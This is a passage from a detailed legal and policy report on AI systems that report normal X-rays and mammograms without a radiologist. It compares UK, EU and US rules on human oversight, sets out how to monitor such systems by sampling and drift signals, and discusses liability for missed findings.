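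The objection is partly right about human oversight. The MDR contains nothing like Article 14 of the AI Act, so the two laws do not overlap here. A notified body may ask how a manufacturer will control the risk of missed findings, and the manufacturer may include human checks in its answer, but Article 14 is more definite because it lists what overseers must be able to do. Losing the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers would matter even more, because the MDR mostly regulates manufacturers.

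The revision could also make the law clearer. The Commission's proposal includes powers to write specific AI requirements for medical devices, and some delegations want to add to them. Device-specific rules could state when AI may report without a clinician, how many cleared scans a hospital must re-read and who must be able to stop the system. Article 14 does not directly specify any of these. If the EU removed medical devices from the AI Act without writing such rules, the GDPR, radiation law and national medical rules would determine how much human oversight AI-only reporting needs.

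## What British and American rules allow

The EU's AI Act leaves room to argue about whether a person must look at every scan. British radiation law leaves much less, because it requires a trained person to interpret every X-ray. The US has no such general rule. The main obstacle to AI-only reporting there is that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has built its categories for radiology AI around a clinician who reads the scan.

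### Britain requires an operator for every X-ray

*The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, known as IR(ME)R, apply to X-rays, CT scans and mammograms in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own version. The regulations don't apply to MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation. They aim to protect people from unnecessary radiation, which includes radiation from a scan that nobody interprets.

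Four rules together keep a person in the process:

1. Under regulation 12(9), the hospital must take steps to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure.
2. Regulation 2 defines clinical evaluation as interpreting the resulting information, "including the outcome and implications". It counts this as a practical aspect of the exposure, like taking the image.
3. Operators carry out the practical aspects. An operator is "any person" whom the hospital has entitled to do the task, and regulation 10(4) makes operators responsible for what they do.
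4. Regulation 17 bars operators from tasks for which they lack adequate training.

The operator doesn't have to be a radiologist. *IR(ME)R* (2026), guidance that the Royal College of Radiologists wrote with other professional bodies and government radiation specialists, gives the example of an intensive care doctor who checks on a chest X-ray that a tube is in the right place, then writes the result in the patient's notes. That is a complete clinical evaluation if the hospital has trained and entitled the doctor to do it.

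A manufacturer would have only a weak argument that it was the operator. The regulations never mention AI, and the words "any person" could cover a company, because a company can be a person in British law. But regulation 10(3) lets hospitals allocate practical aspects to "individuals", and the training rules require practical experience that a company can't have.

*The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) narrowed the gap further by extending the definition of equipment to include software that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation". The law therefore treats such AI as an operator's tool. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* (2024) says more directly that the software "cannot be used autonomously". This guidance isn't binding, and only a court could settle the matter,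 but the bodies that enforce the regulations may rely on the guidance. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* tells developers the same thing about autonomous use.

### Does a signature make it lawful?

Nash and colleagues conclude that UK law prohibits autonomous reporting because a human operator must be the final signatory. Oxipit's chief executive, Peter Corscadden, agrees that IR(ME)R doesn't currently permit it "unless certain conditions are met". He thinks there is less cause for concern if a radiologist can sign the automatic report and the hospital has good quality checks. He also suggests that the legal barrier may be a misunderstanding.

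Nash and colleagues are right about AI-only reporting. If a radiologist looks at each film, agrees with the draft and signs it, the arrangement is lawful, but it is decision support, not autonomous reporting. Corscadden also describes sending the AI's reports to a low-priority queue where radiologists can sign them "if desired". IR(ME)R requires an evaluation of each exposure, so leaving any film uninterpreted by a trained person would break the rules. Quality checks can't replace that evaluation, because the regulations require audits and equipment testing as well.

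The rules are less clear about when a radiologist must read the film. When two NHS trusts used Behold.ai's software, a radiologist read each film only after the AI had reported it as normal. Regulation 12(9) sets no deadline, so the later reading probably counted as the evaluation. But the GP could have acted on the AI's report in the meantime, which looks like the autonomous use that the guidance rules out. This arrangement gives patients faster results but doesn't save radiologists any reading time.

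Corscadden's best point is about films that radiologists don't report at all. He cites a 2024 survey in which 33% of UK radiology departments were issuing automatic reports or leaving some studies unreported because they lacked capacity. This is lawful if another trained clinician has interpreted the film and recorded the result. If nobody has, the hospital is already breaking the rule that bars AI-only reporting, and the patient would probably be better off with the AI's opinion than with none. But it would be better for the AI to pick out the suspicious films and for a clinician to read those first.

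### Signing reports in bulk

Suppose the radiologist in the earlier example selects all 283 draft reports and signs them with one click. Three of the films are abnormal, and the radiologist catches none of them.

Signing in bulk wouldn't satisfy IR(ME)R. The Royal College of Radiologists describes clinical evaluation as the assessment of an image or test result by a trained operator, and a signature as taking responsibility for that specific task. The radiologist would be recording 283 assessments that never took place. The College lets people delegate work if they oversee, review or check it, so a hospital might argue that the radiologist had delegated the reading to the AI and was overseeing it. But the College is writing about delegation to another competent individual, and software is not one.

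Bulk signing is also worse oversight than openly letting the AI report alone and auditing a sample. Re-reading 28 of the 283 films would take about five minutes, and doing so over many sessions would show roughly how often the AI was wrong. Bulk signing supplies only a person to blame. It gives no estimate of the error rate, and the signed reports can't be used to detect drift because they always match the AI's output.

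An inspector could detect it fairly easily, since the College expects reporting systems to record the time of every entry, and nobody can read 283 films in a minute. A radiologist who opens each film for two seconds is harder to deal with, because IR(ME)R sets no minimum reading time. The regulations can require someone to look at a film but can't ensure that they read it carefully.

Data protection law comes closer to that question. Nash and colleagues note that UK law gives patients rights over significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and they expect hospitals to need to offer an opt-out. Parliament rewrote these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". A bulk signature would almost certainly not count as meaningful involvement. For decisions that use health data, the Act keeps tight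 limits similar to those in the EU's GDPR.

Ministers could amend IR(ME)R to allow AI-only reports, as they amended it in 2024 to cover software. The EU directive behind the regulations no longer binds Britain. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies, regulators, companies and patients to agree on safety thresholds first. Ministers would also have to specify who is responsible for an evaluation that no operator carried out. They would have to address the word "implications" too, because software that only labels the smoker's film normal doesn't assess whether he needs a CT scan.

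### Learner plates for AI

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had set up the commission a year earlier as an independent adviser, and the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the public broadly supports AI in healthcare if it comes with strong safety standards, "meaningful human oversight" and openness about when it is used. In workshops with 78 members of the public, participants' top priority was accuracy, and they considered human oversight critical.

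None of this settles whether a person must check each result. The Commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, says patients want AI that supports clinicians and doesn't replace them, and that the recommendations deliver this. Yet the Commission also wants the MHRA to authorise new models in stages, an approach it compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the early stage could take place at healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI.

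The Commission had discussed autonomy more directly at an earlier meeting. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* summarises minutes obtained by the Health Service Journal. The minutes record a proposal that oversight of AI that plans and acts with little supervision should "mirror" the way the health service assesses its professionals. Such a system would have to prove capable over time before it took on more complex work.

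The comparison with a trainee is useful but incomplete, because a senior radiologist can question a trainee about a difficult film and learn how they think, and a trainee doesn't change overnight through a software update. AI would have to be authorised mostly on its results, and serious misses are rare enough that measuring them takes many films. At the Birmingham rate of 1.5 per 1,000 cleared films, supervisors who read 20,000 cleared films would expect to find about 30 serious misses, which would put the true rate between roughly 1 and 2 per 1,000. A hospital the size of Leiden's would need about five years to clear that many films, so several hospitals would have to pool their results. The supervising radiologists would also have to read the films without seeing the AI's readings, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to overlook its misses.

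The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026 and set out a UK-wide approach to implementing them, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for testing how to regulate medical AI. This phase focuses on monitoring products once they are in use.

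Staged authorisation wouldn't by itself make AI-only X-ray reports lawful. The MHRA decides whether companies may supply a device, while in England the Care Quality Commission enforces IR(ME)R, which governs what hospitals do with each exposure. Even if an AI product passed every MHRA stage, an operator could still have to interpret each film. The headline recommendations in the MHRA's announcement don't include a change to that requirement.

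### The American test for decision support

In the US, the first legal question is whether software counts as a medical device at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA regulation. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitor.
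- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a program reads in a patient's record that he smokes, coughs and has lost weight, and recommends a CT scan. If it shows the doctor the guideline and the facts it used, so that the doctor can check the reasoning, it may be exempt from regulation. A program that finds a shadow on his chest X-ray can't be exempt, however well its output is explained, because it analyses an image.

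Congress made the exclusion of image analysis a separate condition, so the software fails the test even if a radiologist can check the AI's finding about a shadow by looking at the film. AI-only reporting would also fail other parts of the test, because the software makes the decision in place of a professional and nobody reviews the basis for it before the report takes effect.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change helps makers of software that works from records and guidelines, but the statute still excludes software that analyses scans from the exemption.

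### How the FDA classes radiology AI

The FDA puts devices in Class I, II or III according to risk. Most radiology AI is in Class II, and a company can usually get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's main categories for this software also describe what the clinician does.

| Type of software | What it does | What the clinician still does |
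|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to scans that may be urgent | Reads every scan, including those without an alert |
| Detection | Marks suspicious areas | Reviews the whole image |
| Diagnosis | Assesses a suspicious area, for example for signs of cancer | Makes the diagnosis, using other information too |

Some products combine detection and diagnosis. The FDA defines detection software as not meant to replace a radiologist's review, and its definitions of diagnostic software also preserve the clinician's judgment. A product that reported normal films without a radiologist wouldn't fit any of these categories. In the EU, by contrast, ChestLink could share a class with products that only assist radiologists.

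The FDA does not appear to have authorised any radiology product to report scans with no radiologist. A company that wanted to sell one would probably have to ask the agency to create a new category or seek full approval for a Class III device. The agency created a category for autonomous diagnosis when it authorised IDx-DR to screen for diabetic eye disease.

Doctors can legally use an authorised device in ways the FDA hasn't reviewed, so a hospital might try to let detection software clear films on its own. The manufacturer couldn't promote the software for that purpose, and if the software missed a cancer, the hospital would have no FDA-reviewed evidence to cite for using it that way.

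### Drafting tools on a faster track

The FDA has given two report-drafting tools a breakthrough designation, which is for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of very serious conditions. The designation gives companies closer contact with the agency and priority review, but it doesn't allow them to sell the product. Aidoc announced in June that First Read had received the designation for drafting chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.Rad 2, which also uses earlier scans and the patient's history, has received one too (Yesil, *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts*, 2026).

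Both tools write preliminary text for a radiologist to review, so neither designation suggests that the FDA is ready to remove the radiologist. Yesil reports that in preliminary studies Harrison.Rad 2 cut reporting times by 49% and identified 63% of the abnormalities that unaided radiologists had missed. If drafting saved close to that much time on most scans, it would reduce radiologists' workload far more than ChestLink does. But the 49% figure doesn't distinguish time saved on typing from time saved by examining the scan less.

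### Professional bodies, states and payment

The American College of Radiology has been sceptical of autonomous AI for years. In a joint 2020 letter, the College and RSNA told the FDA that, without more rigorous testing and surveillance, the agency was unlikely to be able to provide reasonable assurance that autonomous radiology AI was safe and effective. The College was also among the societies behind the 2024 statement by Brady and colleagues. Like its British counterpart, it has an interest in protecting radiologists' work, but its demand for monitoring after sale is consistent with the evidence on drift.

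American rules restrict AI-only reporting more firmly in breast screening. Federal rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act set qualifications for the physicians who interpret mammograms and require each report to name the interpreting physician. An American clinic therefore couldn't use Vara's software to clear mammograms without a physician, even if the FDA authorised it, unless those rules changed.

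States regulate the practice of medicine, and some have begun to write rules for AI. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Read literally, this would require a practitioner to review every normal report the AI wrote. The law is less clear about a system that no practitioner is using, though a hospital would then have to explain who was practising medicine. IDx-DR shows that state licensing laws don't always prevent autonomous diagnosis, but its task is much simpler than reporting a chest X-ray.

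Payment rules also give hospitals a reason to keep the radiologist. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays a separate fee for a physician's interpretation of a scan. A hospital that let AI report alone could not charge this fee, so it could lose money even if it saved a radiologist's time.

### Where each system puts the human

| | Where the human is required | What AI-only chest X-ray reporting would need |
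|---|---|---|
| EU | Overseeing the system under the AI Act, if its duties take effect for medical devices, and clinically responsible for each exposure under radiation law | A certified product and national rules that accept system-level oversight |
| Great Britain | Interpreting each exposure, as a trained operator | An amendment to IR(ME)R and a lawful basis for automated decisions |
| US | Reading the scan, in the FDA's descriptions of existing types of product | FDA authorisation for a new kind of product, and state rules that allow its use |

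The British approach protects patients even if a manufacturer overstates what its product can do, because the hospital needs an operator regardless of the label. But it takes no account of how accurate the AI is or how long patients wait. It also depends on the type of scanner, so IR(ME)R would stop an excellent AI from reporting a chest X-ray alone but not a much worse one from reporting an MRI scan alone. In the US, a company with strong evidence could ask the FDA to authorise AI-only chest X-ray reports without waiting for Congress to change the law. The outcome therefore depends more on the evidence for a particular product and on how strictly the FDA judges it.

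## Monitoring and liability when no clinician reads the scan

A hospital that lets AI report normal scans on its own still has to find out how often the AI is wrong, and someone has to be accountable to the patients whose disease it misses. Both are harder without a clinician's report on each scan.

The main British guidance on monitoring, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) from the Royal College of Radiologists, assumes that clinicians still read the scans. It recommends comparing the AI's output with pathology results or the patient's eventual outcome where possible, but a department will often have only the radiologist's report to compare it with. In one of the College's examples, the AI and the radiologists disagree about collapsed lungs on 3% of films in one audit and 8% two audits later, so the department investigates. If the AI had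 cleared those films alone, there would be no radiologists' reports to compare with its output. The department could still count how often radiologists overrule the AI on the films it flags, but this would only reveal false alarms and not disease the AI had missed.

Under AI-only reporting, the radiographer who takes the image is also the last person to look at it. In a hypothetical case from the College, a radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's CT head scan but tells nobody, assuming that the AI will alert the radiologist. The AI isn't approved for children, so it sends no alert, and a radiologist finds the bleeding several hours later. With AI-only reporting, there might be no later reading to find it. The College suggests having radiographers flag critical findings directly to radiologists, which takes little effort and would matter more if nobody else was going to look at the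 scan.

### Re-reading a random sample

The most direct way to replace the missing reports is to have radiologists read some of the cleared films anyway. The College suggests first running a new AI in "shadow mode", in which clinicians can't see its results. A hospital could permanently keep a random tenth of cleared films in that mode. Radiologists would report them in the ordinary worklist without knowing what the AI had decided, which would protect the audit from automation bias.

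The College leaves the sample size to each department, but the arithmetic is simple. If the AI misses something on a share *p* of the films it clears, the chance that a random sample of *n* cleared films contains no misses is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For a miss rate of 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. A hospital that re-reads 3,000 films and finds no miss can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. If it finds one miss, it needs about 4,700 films in total for the same confidence.

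The table applies this to a hospital about the size of Leiden's, where the AI clears 4,000 films a year and radiologists re-read a tenth of them, at a minute per film.

| Miss rate to rule out | Films to re-read, with no miss | Radiologist's time | Time to collect the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5 hours | 9 months |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 hours | 7.5 years |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 100 hours | 15 years |

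The hospital can spare fifty hours, but seven and a half years is much too long, because the company will have updated the software several times by then and each significant update makes the earlier results less relevant. The hospital could finish in a year by re-reading three-quarters of its cleared films, but it would lose most of the benefit of AI-only reporting.

Pooling results across hospitals solves much of this. Twenty such hospitals, each re-reading a tenth of its cleared films, would together reach 3,000 films in about four and a half months, provided they used the same version and threshold. But a pooled average can hide a problem at one hospital. If a new scanner raised one hospital's miss rate from 0.1% to 2%, the pooled rate would rise only to about 0.2%. That hospital's own sample would contain about eight misses a year instead of one every two or three years. Hospitals should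 pool their results to estimate the overall miss rate and also watch their own for sudden changes.

Current chest X-ray software would probably fail a test that limited serious misses to 0.1% of cleared films. The two largest British studies found 1.5 and 2.5 per 1,000, so a sample of 3,000 would contain between four and eight on average. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether that many is acceptable, and also allow for mistakes by the radiologists who re-read the films. If the radiologists caught only 71% of the AI's misses, as the unaided readers did in the mammography experiment, finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 would rule out a rate of 0.14%, not 0.1%.

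### Warning signs that need no reader

A department can also monitor the AI's output for changes. The College suggests tracking the share of scans the AI flags, which gives the share it clears. Suppose a site screens 500 women a week and the AI usually clears 57% of them. If nothing has changed, the weekly figure should fall between about 53% and 61% in 19 weeks out of 20, so a week at 70% would justify an immediate check.

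Scanner changes are the obvious thing to monitor. The College describes a case in which a routine software upgrade to mammography machines tripled the AI's recall rate to nearly half of all examinations. Under AI-only reporting, that fault would have given radiologists much more work but would have been fairly safe. A fault in the opposite direction would make the AI report cancers as normal, and the only immediate sign might be fewer scans sent to radiologists.

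Updates to the AI can be just as disruptive. One hospital compared two versions of software that measures lung nodules and found that they gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change follow-up. Before switching, a hospital could run the old and new versions on the same recent scans and have radiologists read the scans that only the new version would clear.

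The share of scans the AI clears is a poor measure of missed disease because so few scans show disease. In the German screening data, radiologists found 1.7 cancers per 10,000 examinations that the AI had tagged normal. If that rate doubled, the share cleared would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

### How ATMON works

Vara built its monitoring system, ATMON (short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), to support its AI-only mammography reports. The company's two announcements describe it as follows:

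1. It sets an operating point for each screening site and monitors it.
2. It tracks changes in the site's mammography hardware.
3. It checks whether the system is running properly and follows daily performance signals.
4. It watches the site's cancer detection and recall rates.
5. If any of these signals moves outside defined limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* describes the last step, returning a site to human reading, as automatic. The announcements don't give the limits that trigger it. If the limits are tight, chance variation would keep sending sites back to human reading, while loose limits could let a fault continue for months.

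They don't say how quickly each signal arrives either, but the way screening works gives a rough idea. The table uses the same site, which screens 500 women a week, and adds interval cancers, which Vara doesn't list among ATMON's signals.

| Signal | When it is informative | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or software | The same day | A reason to check accuracy |
| Failed or delayed analyses | The same day | A technical fault |
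| Share of examinations cleared | Within about a week | A large shift in the AI's scores |
| Recall rate | Within weeks | A problem among women whose examinations still go to a radiologist |
| Cancers found at screening | A month or two for a collapse, about a year for a fall of 20% | A serious loss of accuracy |
| Interval cancers | Two years or more | Cancers that the AI may have missed |

ATMON should therefore detect a gross failure quickly, but it is much less likely to detect a modest increase in missed cancers. At the German rates, the site would find about 174 cancers a year and the AI would miss two or three among the examinations it cleared. If the AI's misses doubled, the site would find about 171 or 172, a drop too small to distinguish from ordinary chance, which can move the total by 25 in either direction. Vara doesn't mention re-reading a random sample of cleared examinations,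 which would be the most useful addition. Vara says its software already handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, so a pooled sample could be very large.

Returning a site to human reading also requires available radiologists. This is easy for one site, where two radiologists each spending 39 seconds on 285 cleared examinations a week would need about six hours in total. If a faulty update affected every site at once, and the AI had been clearing 57% of 250,000 examinations a month, radiologists would have to find about 3,100 extra hours a month at short notice.

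### Waiting for the diagnosis

Re-reading can't reveal disease that both the AI and the radiologist miss. To find those cases, a department has to link scans reported as normal to later diagnoses, as breast screening programmes do with interval cancers. Radiologists should then review the original scan of each patient who was later diagnosed, preferably mixed with scans from healthy patients so that they don't know which are which.

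The earlier scans need to be reviewed because a later cancer doesn't prove that the AI made a mistake. In the Swiss study of interval cancers, most of the earlier mammograms showed no sign of the disease. Linked records also cover every cleared scan instead of a sample, but they arrive too late to protect the next patient. A programme therefore needs quicker signals to stop a fault, as well as linked records to check whether those signals were reliable.

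### Who answers for a missed finding

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement doesn't bind the courts, but judges may well take notice of it.

If a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report and overlooks a tumour, the ordinary test for negligence, known as the Bolam test, applies. A court asks whether a responsible body of radiologists would have supported what the radiologist did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a clinician who doesn't understand the tool or doesn't oversee it properly risks being found negligent. A radiologist could also be negligent for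 refusing to use an AI that is good at finding tumours. But if the radiologist reasonably relied on an AI that was wrong, the claim against them may fail, and the patient may have to pursue the developer.

Under AI-only reporting, no clinician reads the film, so a claim would have to be about how the hospital chose, configured and monitored the AI, or about the AI itself. NHS hospitals have a duty of care to their patients that they can't pass on to anyone else. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and harms a patient with it. The hospital can't escape liability by arguing that a defect was the developer's fault. It can try to recover the money from the developer afterwards, which is much easier if the developer agreed to this in the purchase contract. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports the taskforce's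 view that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input.

The manufacturer's instructions for use affect who is liable, because they define which patients the AI is for and what the hospital must do. The College advises hospitals to get the manufacturer's written confirmation of which patients and uses it has validated the tool for. The table gives the likely outcome of some hypothetical cases.

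| What happened | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| The instructions require a radiologist to read every film. One signs a draft without noticing an obvious tumour. | The radiologist's employer |
| The instructions require a radiologist, but the hospital lets the AI report alone. | The hospital |
| The instructions allow AI-only reports for adults. The hospital sends a child's film. | The hospital |
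| The hospital follows the instructions, but an update makes the AI miss large tumours. | The manufacturer, and perhaps the hospital if it ignored warning signs |
| The hospital follows the instructions, and the AI misses a faint tumour at its advertised error rate. | Possibly nobody |

The last case is the most troubling because AI-only reporting will produce it even when everything works as planned. The patient would also have to prove that proper care would probably have made a difference. For each of the 28 abnormalities that the AI missed in the study by Dyer and colleagues, one of two radiologists had also called the scan normal. A patient in that position could show only an even chance that a radiologist would have caught the finding, and English law requires more than that. A government that allowed AI-only reporting could require hospitals or manufacturers to use some of what they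 gain from it to compensate such patients through a fund.

The law on liability for clinical AI is unsettled. The National Commission on healthcare AI received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that 77% to 88% of respondents in each group considered the legal framework insufficient or full of significant gaps. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes case law on AI harm as limited, and 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says few cases have reached the courts. There is no well-known ruling, in Britain or elsewhere, on a clinician or hospital that missed something on a scan while using AI. A little-noticed ruling may exist, and settlements usually stay private.

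### What mock jurors thought

Most malpractice claims settle or take years, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), so researchers have tested invented cases on members of the public. Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with false labels, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In the two cases, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), a radiologist missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

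| Brain bleed case | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors knew its error rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the AI had also missed the bleed, this clearly helped the defence only if jurors were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. A hospital can measure this rate by re-reading films the AI has cleared. Such an audit could therefore help defend the hospital in court, but it could also show that the hospital knew about a problem and carried on.

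The second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist used the AI. The 282 participants acted as jurors and read about a patient with a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist disagreed with the AI, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The gap of 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although its true size could be from about 11 to 33 points.

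In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said practices will have to weigh the lower liability against the extra reading time. The patient's scan and injury were the same in both versions, and the Milan mammography study suggests that forming an opinion first does little to stop radiologists from following the AI when it is wrong. A hospital could therefore spend extra radiologist time on double reading and make its doctors easier to defend without making them noticeably more accurate.

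American courts use juries for these cases, but English judges decide negligence claims without one, and German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 248 German physicians as well as 2,560 members of the American and German public. The case involved a chemotherapy dose, not a scan. Experts, too, seem to penalise doctors for overruling an AI. When the AI recommended standard care, the German physicians rated the reasonableness of a doctor who accepted its advice at 6.03 out of 7 and that of one who rejected it at 5.31.

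In all of these experiments, jurors could blame a doctor, so the results don't show how jurors would react to a scan that no clinician had read. They might accept a low error rate as a good defence, or they might be angrier with the hospital for choosing not to have a clinician read the scan.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to claim against a manufacturer. It covers products that go on sale after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Patients don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. Several of the changes matter for AI that reports scans:

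- Software is explicitly a product, whether or not the company sells it with a machine.
- Manufacturers remain liable for defects that come from their own later updates, or from failing to supply an update that safety required.
- A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the case is too technical for the patient to prove fully but the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut this.
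- A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that someone else, such as a radiologist, was also at fault.

The last rule weakens the concern that clinicians take the blame for faulty software. If a defective AI misses a tumour and a radiologist signs the report, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

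It is harder to say whether one missed tumour makes the AI defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court has to consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. A manufacturer could argue that no one is entitled to expect an AI with a published sensitivity of 99% to find everything. The patient could reply that people can expect more of software that reports alone than of software that helps a radiologist. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, which might help patients in breast screening. A warning that a radiologist must check every result wouldn't fully protect a manufacturer that could foresee busy hospitals skipping the check.

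A hospital counts as a manufacturer under these rules if it develops software for its own use. It might also count as one if it substantially modifies a company's software, for example by changing the operating point so that the AI clears far more scans than the company intended.

Time limits could still prevent some patients from suing. A patient has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and whom to sue, but the right to compensation normally ends 10 years after the product went on sale, whenever the scan took place. If the AI missed a woman's cancer in the product's ninth year on the market, she could have about a year left to sue. The limit rises to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, and a substantial modification to the product starts a new period. To bring a claim, a patient would need to know which version of the AI read her mammogram, what score it gave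 and what the threshold was, so hospitals should keep those records for much longer than the six months that the AI Act requires.

ChestLink and Vara's software were both on sale before the cut-off, so courts may have to decide whether a later version, or a copy supplied to a new hospital, counts as a new product. EU countries must write the directive into national law, and by late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany was among 12 countries with draft laws, while Spain had made no publicly known progress.

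The directive leaves negligence claims against hospitals and doctors to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that MEPs were split over the idea in October. According to Clyde & Co, the Law Commission plans to review the definition of a product in Britain, where software sold without hardware may not count as one.
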